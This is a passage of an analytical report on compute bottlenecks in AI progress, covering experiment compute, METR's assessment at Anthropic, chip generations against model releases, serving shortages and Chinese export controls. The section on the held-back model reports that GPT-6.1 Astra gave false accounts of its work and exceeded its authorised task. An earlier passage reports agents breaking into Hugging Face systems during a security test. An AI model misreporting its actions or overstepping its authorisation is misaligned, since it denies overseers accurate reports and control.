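The growth doesn't prove that discoveries now require more compute, because researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not smaller ones would be enough. On the other hand, Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out every failed attempt and much of the later work to check that an innovation holds up in large models. OpenAI's split between final runs and other research compute suggests that the omitted part is large. Barnett also could not include innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret, or any made for reinforcement learning.

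The transformer shows that a design can take little computing power to discover but much more to confirm. Its inventors needed one machine, but Gundlach's group found that most of its advantage over older designs appeared only as models grew. Researchers limited to small machines could have invented the transformer without ever learning how good it was.

### Smaller tests and better guesses

If laboratories can't run enough full-size tests, they can look for ways to need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier on the number of experiments. A laboratory that can predict the result of a full-size run from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run. A fixed multiplier leaves their conclusion unchanged, because it raises the ceiling only once. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting the results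 of large runs from small tests, the multiplier would keep rising, with the same effect as a growing supply of chips.

Choosing better experiments would also help. If better judgement raised the success rate from one experiment in twenty to one in ten, the same chips would produce twice as many successes. There is some evidence that AI can supply such judgement. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with those of its models, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, choosing well among options a person has laid out is easier than finding good options, and even perfect judgement could raise a one-in-twenty success rate at most twentyfold.

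OpenAI is more hopeful. In the article that accompanied its loss record, it says that researchers have often overlooked simple improvements for years, and that an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027. It concedes that deep learning relies more on experimentation than mathematics does. A promising change to a large model has to be tested in training runs, which require GPUs, while a proof can be confirmed without them.

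The main argument on the other side is that some algorithms are useless without scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stops at 100, improvements pay off until A reaches 100 and then do nothing until the developer gets more chips. No amount of research labour changes that.

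They also suggest in reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute kept growing and large-scale work was rewarded. On this view, researchers with scarce chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as universities already do. Barnett likewise expects scarcity to push researchers towards experiments that use less compute.

The reply is reasonable, but switching to small-scale algorithms would probably slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach's group that gains are about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If scarce computing power pushed everyone to work at small scale, and nobody found better small-scale algorithms than universities do now, progress would fall to about 1.5-fold a year. That is close to the rate in the complements case for a developer with a flat budget.

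Improvements that are easy to test also tend to run out. Tuning a program stops helping once the program nears the chip's peak speed, and speeding up one part of a job has limits too. If two steps each use half of the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Further progress then depends on the harder step, which may need large experiments to improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and expect AI to cause such spurts because it helps most where results are easy to check.

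In METR's small-scale trial of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments are 80% of the cost, running the agents themselves for free would make a run only 20% cheaper. Part of the experiment cost was waste, since the agents had constant access to four H100 servers and probably ran more tests than they needed.

But the agents were limited by the ideas they could find, not by chips. Their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and more experiments didn't help. Human contributors were still finding improvements for about $2,500 in labour per 1%. The speedrun is a favourable setting for agents because a test takes less than two minutes. For changes to the pretraining of the largest models, METR notes, the true effect may not be clear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on compute.

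### When the researchers also run on chips

AI agents complicate the production function because they are labour that runs on compute. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running experiments and running the agents that design the experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute used by agents. It acknowledges that experiments could be the bottleneck, but leaves the full accounting to later research.

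Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. In the economists' model, a company spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper only if that input can substitute for others. The growth is therefore some evidence against a hard compute limit, but weak evidence, because coding agents had barely been useful before and use of any new tool starts from nothing.

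Some of the agents' labour can also replace compute. If an agent catches a failing training run at midnight instead of the next morning, the laboratory saves hours of GPU time.

But the agents also use chips that could run experiments. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI has 1,000 researchers and that each uses $2,000 of AI a day. Over 250 working days, their agents would cost $500 million. If half of OpenAI's $16 billion cloud spending in 2025 went to research, its research compute bill was roughly $8 billion, and the agents would take about 6% of that. If each researcher used ten times as much, the agents would take more than 60%, and OpenAI could run far fewer experiments.

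Better AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and this loop could in principle overcome slow chip progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. On past trends, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capability. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research output, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

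Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported that the strongest Claude models of early 2026 made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. It also covers people's work but not their experiments. If labour and compute have equal weight and fall between complements and substitutes, four times the labour only doubles research output, a gain of about 4% per point.

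By this estimate, software could not have accelerated on its own, but the researchers expect the figure to rise as models improve. They call the calculation very rough. It also leaves out the recent surge in compute for agents, so research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year. In a note on the paper, two of the researchers say the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR (2026)).

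### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best look so far inside a leading developer and the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its findings at length. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

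METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and found no evidence that any of them would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's researchers also disagreed on some points.

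The assessment does not show that software can keep improving without more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute may have kept growing at its old rate, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. METR studied a company with a rapidly growing supply of chips, so its finding about the next twelve months is weak evidence about a company whose supply has stalled.

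The gap between how productive people feel and how fast the models improve may be more revealing. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the pace of progress had only doubled. In the production function with a = 0.5 and compute unchanged, 12 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the output if labour and compute are complements (r = −1) and about 5 times if they are substitutes (r = 0.5).

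The observed doubling looks much more like the first. But the figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speedup. If the true figure were about 3.3, the substitutes case would predict a doubling. Some of the gain may also not have reached a finished model yet.

The next year should help to distinguish these explanations. With r = −1 and equal weights, research output cannot more than double, however good the agents become, unless Anthropic's experiments grow faster than before. If progress reaches three or four times the old pace without a matching increase in chips, that version of the bottleneck is wrong. If the agents improve greatly and progress stays near double, a shortage of experiments becomes a likely reason.

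People still direct the research. In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards a system that designs its own successor, but adds the condition "given enough compute".

Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Assigning teams random amounts of each would be more reliable but expensive. Anthropic probably already has relevant data, since METR saw its figures on compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on agents. Outsiders can't check what those figures imply about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.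 McCandlish says it did so to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing others how to go faster.

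## Do chip generations set how often new AI models are released?

Chip generations mostly don't set how often new AI models are released. Nvidia starts a new chip generation about every two years. In the 20 months when Blackwell was its newest generation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released at least 22 major models. Hardware has more influence on how large a new model can be and how many people can use it at once.

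### Nvidia's calendar and the model calendar

Nvidia announces a chip at least seven months before the first systems ship, and data centres then need more time to install it in large numbers.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First shipments | October 2022 | late 2024 | August 2026 |
| Volume sales | during 2023 | quarter to January 2025 | quarter to October 2026 |

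Hopper was slightly late. Nvidia had promised the H100 for the third quarter of 2022 and missed that date, Smith (2022) reported in *NVIDIA*. Other manufacturers' servers came in October, and Nvidia's own followed in early 2023. Blackwell sold quickly, with $11 billion of revenue in its first large quarter, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, but the GB200 racks were still unreliable in August 2025. Rubin has gone more smoothly. In mid-2026 Nvidia planned to begin production shipments in the autumn, and the first racks went out in August. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told investors the big cloud companies had Rubin running in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks had taken.

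The next table sets the main model releases beside these dates. It leaves out small and specialised versions, such as Google's Flash models.

| Period | Nvidia | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2025 | Blackwell in volume | GPT-4.5, o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| May–Aug 2025 | GB200 racks still unreliable | GPT-5 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | |
| Sep–Dec 2025 | 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold by year end | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
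| Jan–Apr 2026 | Rubin announced | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| May–Aug 2026 | First Rubin shipments | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | |
| Sep–Nov 2026 | Rubin in volume | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

From January 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI released eight of these models, or one every two and a half months. Anthropic released eleven and Google three.

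Fourteen of the 22 therefore came from companies that depend less on Nvidia's release schedule. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. Anthropic had relied mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips until November 2025, when Nvidia announced that Anthropic would run on Nvidia infrastructure for the first time. OpenAI uses Nvidia chips but seldom says which ones it used for a particular model. When it launched GPT-5.2, it listed H100s, H200s and GB200 racks as its training hardware, which covers two chip generations.

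In terms of computing power alone, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 Claude models on H100s, which Nvidia announced in 2022. Most of those models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth, about 30,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and xAI already had a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024.

The number of releases is a poor measure of progress. Fable 5.1 was only a small step up from Fable 5, while some jumps between models are several times as large. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up, it ran one version of the test on values interpolated between record-setting models, because otherwise a company that releases more often would seem to improve faster. That version also found a speedup.

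### What has to happen before a release

A developer that builds a model from scratch pretrains it, trains it further with reinforcement learning, tests it and then installs it on enough chips to serve customers. Developers rarely publish how long each step takes, but a few dates are public.

Pretraining is the stage of model development that depends most on hardware, because it needs a very large block of connected chips for weeks or months. OpenAI's pretraining run for GPT-4 lasted 90 to 100 days. A developer that wants a bigger run than its largest cluster can handle has to wait for a new data centre. Most releases avoid this wait by building on an existing base model, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 apparently did.

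Reinforcement learning and testing seem to take a few months in total. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of its Astra model on 28 August. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 81 days later. If that run produced GPT-6.2, OpenAI finished training, testing and launch preparation within 81 days of the restart. OpenAI did not name the version the run was for, so this is only a guess at how long these steps usually take.

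The same post shows that safety work can set the timetable even when chips are available. OpenAI had stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents, during a security test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back the larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, until it had set stricter rules for where the models train. OpenAI also delayed the original Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. In those four weeks, OpenAI was testing and strengthening protections for a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance.

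Serving is the other step that has to wait for chips, because a larger model needs more racks to handle the same number of customers. Cloud companies needed a month to get Rubin running, so a model that runs well only on Rubin would be delayed by at least a month.

A model built on a new base probably takes about half a year from the start of pretraining. If developers had reliable GB200 racks from about August 2025, the first models pretrained on them would have arrived around February 2026, which is when OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall much faster. This is the best evidence from dates that chip generations affect when large steps happen, even if they don't affect when ordinary releases happen. But the match could be a coincidence, since OpenAI has not published which chips trained those models, and METR found that growth in training compute did not explain the similar speedup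 at Anthropic.

### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear case of a release date that had nothing to do with chips. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. The company had expected a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). Internal tests then found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

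Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, two and a half to seven weeks after OpenAI had planned to release 6.1. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale in the meantime.

In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At 49% a year, chips gain about 5% in speed per dollar over six weeks.

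### When does it pay to wait for faster chips?

A developer could also hold back a run on purpose, to do it on better chips. Suppose a training job would take R years on the chips a fixed budget buys today, and that speed per dollar doubles every T years. If the developer waits w years before buying, the job ends at

w + R × 2^(−w/T).

The first term grows by a day for every day of waiting. The second term shrinks, at first by R × (ln 2)/T days per day. Waiting therefore helps only if

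R > T / ln 2.

With a doubling time of 1.7 years, waiting for faster chips finishes a job sooner only if the job would take more than about 2.5 years on today's chips. If a developer waits a year to start a three-month job, the job takes about two months but ends eleven months later than if it had started today. For a five-year job, which is far longer than any language model takes to train, the best plan is to wait about 1.7 years and then finish in 2.5, which saves nine months.

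Real chips improve in jumps, so there is a period just before a new generation when waiting makes more sense. If a new chip arrives in w months and does k times as much work for the same budget, waiting pays when

R > w / (1 − 1/k).

Rubin gives about 1.4 times the arithmetic per dollar of Blackwell Ultra if a GPU costs $70,000. A developer planning a 100-day run on Blackwell Ultra would have finished sooner by waiting for Rubin only if delivery was less than about four weeks away. For a developer limited by its power connection, the limit would have been about six weeks, because Rubin does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt. Both waits are much shorter than the time between chip generations.

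Better algorithms give a developer more reason to delay a training run than better chips do. A run mostly keeps the recipe it started with, so a developer that starts later can use a better one. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, the work that a dollar buys grows about 4.5-fold a year and doubles every 5.6 months. The run length beyond which it is better to wait and start later then falls from 2.5 years, with chip progress alone, to about 8 months.

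| Length of job if started today | Best wait, chips only | Best wait, chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | none |
| 1 year | none | about 3 months |
| 5 years | about 21 months | about 16 months |

The 8-month threshold is uncertain. It would be about 6 months with the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress and a year with the slowest, but even 6 months is longer than GPT-4's pretraining run. The calculation also leaves out the fact that researchers have to find better algorithms, partly by training models and seeing what goes wrong. A developer that waited would learn less and have nothing new to sell.

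The formula does suggest why developers avoid very long runs. Anthropic's effective compute grows about 18-fold a year when its rising spending is included, which lowers the threshold to about four months. A run much longer than that would probably finish after one that Anthropic started later with more chips and a better recipe. Most of the growth in effective compute comes from higher spending and better algorithms rather than better chips.

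### A better model reaches every chip at once

A company can use an improvement to its software on every suitable chip it already has, but a better chip helps only those who buy it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to paying customers on 17 November, the day it announced the model, while Rubin first shipped seven months after it was announced.

OpenAI's autumn releases show how much can change between chip generations. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表*, 2026). The two models came out about 75 days apart, a period in which chips at their usual pace gain about 8% in speed per dollar.

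These are prices to customers, so a cut in OpenAI's profit margin could explain part of the drop, but not all of it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that takes several steps, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI had lowered the price by 20% for new input and for output, and by 60% for input it had already processed and stored. At those prices, even a task made up entirely of stored input would have cost 40% as much as before, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens. Writing fewer tokens frees up time on any chip.

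A rough calculation shows how slowly a new chip raises the total supply of computing power. If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 26% in a quarter. Rubin made up a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue in its first quarter of production shipments. If a dollar spent on Rubin bought 1.4 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Blackwell Ultra, then choosing Rubin over Blackwell Ultra added about 7% to that quarter's new capacity and 1.5% to the total stock. By comparison, Nvidia's engineers increased training speed by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware in the November 2026 benchmark round.

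The advantage of software has limits. Tuning a program for one kind of chip usually does little for other kinds, although a smaller or more concise model helps on all of them. The gain from a new chip also builds up as more are installed. At this rate of growth, Rubin's gain would apply to more than half of the world's computing power within a year of Rubin becoming the standard purchase.

Old chips remain useful for the same reason. Hopper still brought in about $2 billion in its 13th quarter on sale, in autumn 2025, according to VectorShift, which summarises company earnings calls. Nvidia said at the time that customers were fully using their Blackwell and Hopper chips and even the older A100 generation. New models run on all of these chips if there is enough memory to hold them.

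### When there are too few chips to serve everyone

Hardware does hold back AI products once a model is popular. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce. It modelled how a 72-GPU rack would run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, and corrected the result against 111 real test runs. The corrections were large, since the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, partly because of delays in passing data between GPUs. Epoch AI then multiplied the output per rack by the roughly 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025.

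| Input per request | Output per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 million |

Input that is 16 times as long cuts the output 40-fold, which matters most for coding agents, because their requests are so long.

The Blackwell GPUs could easily handle current use if all requests were short. Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, of which only about 130 million would be output at eight input tokens for each output token. Agents could need much more. Meta's staff each used about a million output tokens a day, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some Apple engineers had budgets that would buy about 25 million from Kimi. At those rates, all the software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion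 tokens a second. The top of that range is eight times what the Blackwell GPUs could deliver at the longest input.

That comparison is probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI treated each request as new, while real coding agents mostly reuse stored results. Those results still take up memory and bandwidth, so reuse reduces the shortage but doesn't end it. The growth rates of supply and demand are more worrying than their levels, because if both continued at the rates Epoch AI estimated, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year.

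Customers had already noticed by then. Anthropic cut its usage quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use Claude at other times. In March, Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* cited Anthropic's status page, which showed 98.92% uptime for its chatbot site over 30 days, or almost eight hours of downtime. Outages can come from faulty software as well as overload, so the uptime figure is weaker evidence of a compute shortage than the quotas are.

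Other companies dropped or postponed products. Amazon blamed limited capacity for slowing its growth, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities for lack of computing power, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. OpenAI also shelved Sora, its video generator, partly to free up chips. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* describes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, said Anthropic had limits and unreliable service because it had not bought enough computing power. Dresser had an incentive to criticise a competitor, but Anthropic later rushed to rent whole data centres, which fits her account.

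Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models while everyday users moved to smaller ones. But by November the list prices of OpenAI's best model had fallen, partly because of competition. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had launched at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra and scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. The shortage is easier to see in subscription limits, which customers reach sooner while paying the same each month. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI presents shorter answers as a way to do more work within those limits.

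Heavy use of the most expensive models is still costly. According to OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 cost about 20 times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, though OpenAI ran its own model one setting below the maximum and Anthropic's at the maximum.

A new chip generation relieves the shortage only as quickly as factories can deliver it. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply, although Rubin was selling faster than any earlier Nvidia product. The company had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, but expected to take only $69 billion of this by the end of January 2027 and another $203 billion in the year after.

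## What happens to developers who cannot get the newest chips?

Chinese AI developers have roughly a sixteenth as much computing power for training as American developers, yet their best models are only about four to seven months behind. The US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, so its developers are a partial test of whether scarce and slow chips hold AI back. The test is only partial because they have also rented Nvidia chips abroad and learned from the outputs of American models. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses its rented chips.

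### What Nvidia may sell to China

The US Commerce Department rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,800. In October 2022 the department restricted exports of chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had almost the same processors as the A100 and H100 but slower links. The department banned those in 2023. After that, the best chip Nvidia could still sell to China was the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's speed.

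Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the gap these rules leave by comparing the H20 with the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip in their data, which has 23.6 times the TPP. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, to approved customers for a 25% fee. Those sales would cut the gap in TPP to 3.54 times and the gap in TPP per dollar from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

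One condition on H200 sales is that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). The gap has also widened since then without any change in the rules, because Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026, is 8.8 times as fast as the H200 on the same measure.

### How many chips China has

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Ascend chips are also much slower. The newest model, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's total output for the year comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

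The main obstacle is HBM, the fast memory beside the processor. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei compares better on work that depends on reading memory quickly. If its Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it has the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

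The shortage also shows in the size of data centres. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI counted its cooling units in satellite images and used the heat they could remove to estimate how much power the chips could draw. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

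China has enough electricity, but its chips use it less efficiently. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt as China's. A Chinese data centre with the same power supply as an American one would therefore have only 40% of its computing capacity.

Chinese developers have far more computing power than Huawei alone could supply. According to the Russian trade-press site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including imported, smuggled and rented chips. That is less than three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The institute also estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China.

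### How far behind are the models?

Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, and these make up most of the best open-weight models. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between China and the US. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag equals 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

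The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The British AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

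*How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concludes that public tests understate how far open models trail the leading ones by almost a factor of two. If the same ratio applies to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap there would be nearly eight months. The private tests are biased too, however, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

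The gap also jumps when a leader releases a new model. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of the increase in the gap came from new tests in the index.

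Even the larger estimates are small next to the difference in computing power. This is clearer from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's scores differ slightly from those on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
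| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that delay explains only about a 1.7-fold saving. The remaining factor of nearly 7 must have other causes, such as better methods at Moonshot, lessons from American models, or errors in the estimates. Epoch AI labels the figures for the two American models speculative.

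A run of that size needs few chips. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth, about 1,700 H100s could train Kimi K2.5 in 100 days. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND compared chips to production lines. A company with few of them can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many or sell them widely. A shortage would then limit the number of experiments and customers before it affected the best model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That fits Heim's argument, although chips are only one reason for the gap.

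### Software for restricted chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 export rule. Slow links matter because V3 is a mixture of experts, so tokens have to travel between chips at every layer. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip to manage this traffic, leaving the rest for arithmetic. They also trained in FP8, an 8-bit number format. The final run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 57 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $6 million, a widely quoted figure that excludes earlier experiments.

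Another DeepSeek method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A transformer has many "attention heads" in each layer, which look back at earlier tokens for relevant information. For every earlier token, each head normally stores two rows of numbers, a key and a value. With V3's 128 heads and 128 numbers per row, each layer would store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token.

DeepSeek instead stores one compressed row of 512 numbers that all the heads share, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. That makes 576 numbers per token, 57 times fewer. The chip reconstructs what each head needs from the compressed row, which takes some extra arithmetic. Many developers already used a simpler saving, in which groups of heads share the same rows. With 16 heads to a group, that method would store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, about 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek's.

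V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes per number. At 88,000 tokens, the median input length in the AgentX tests, the three methods compare as follows.

| How the heads store earlier tokens | Numbers per token in each layer | Memory for 88,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every head separately | 32,768 | about 350 GB |
| Groups of 16 heads | 2,048 | about 22 GB |
| DeepSeek's compressed row | 576 | about 6 GB |

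Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so one conversation stored the first way would fill nearly three chips. With DeepSeek's method, one chip could hold about 20 such conversations if other chips held the model's weights.

Other Chinese developers have also found ways to use less hardware. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November 2026, building it on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights.

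These methods are evidence that scarcity pushes developers towards efficiency. But they also work on better chips, and Chinese developers publish many of them, so American developers can use them too. Efficient software can explain why Chinese models are good for the compute they use, but published methods can't explain why a 16-fold advantage hasn't given American developers a longer lead.

### American chips by other routes

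In 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether the ban covered renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies rented time on chips they could not buy. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access gives China about 1 million of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

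A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. It also covers chips already in place, and existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

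The limit is less than half of what Kimi K2.5 would have needed for a 100-day run, and newer models are larger. But the limit leaves plenty of room for small experiments, since eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. The rule should therefore hurt large training runs much more than the search for new ideas.

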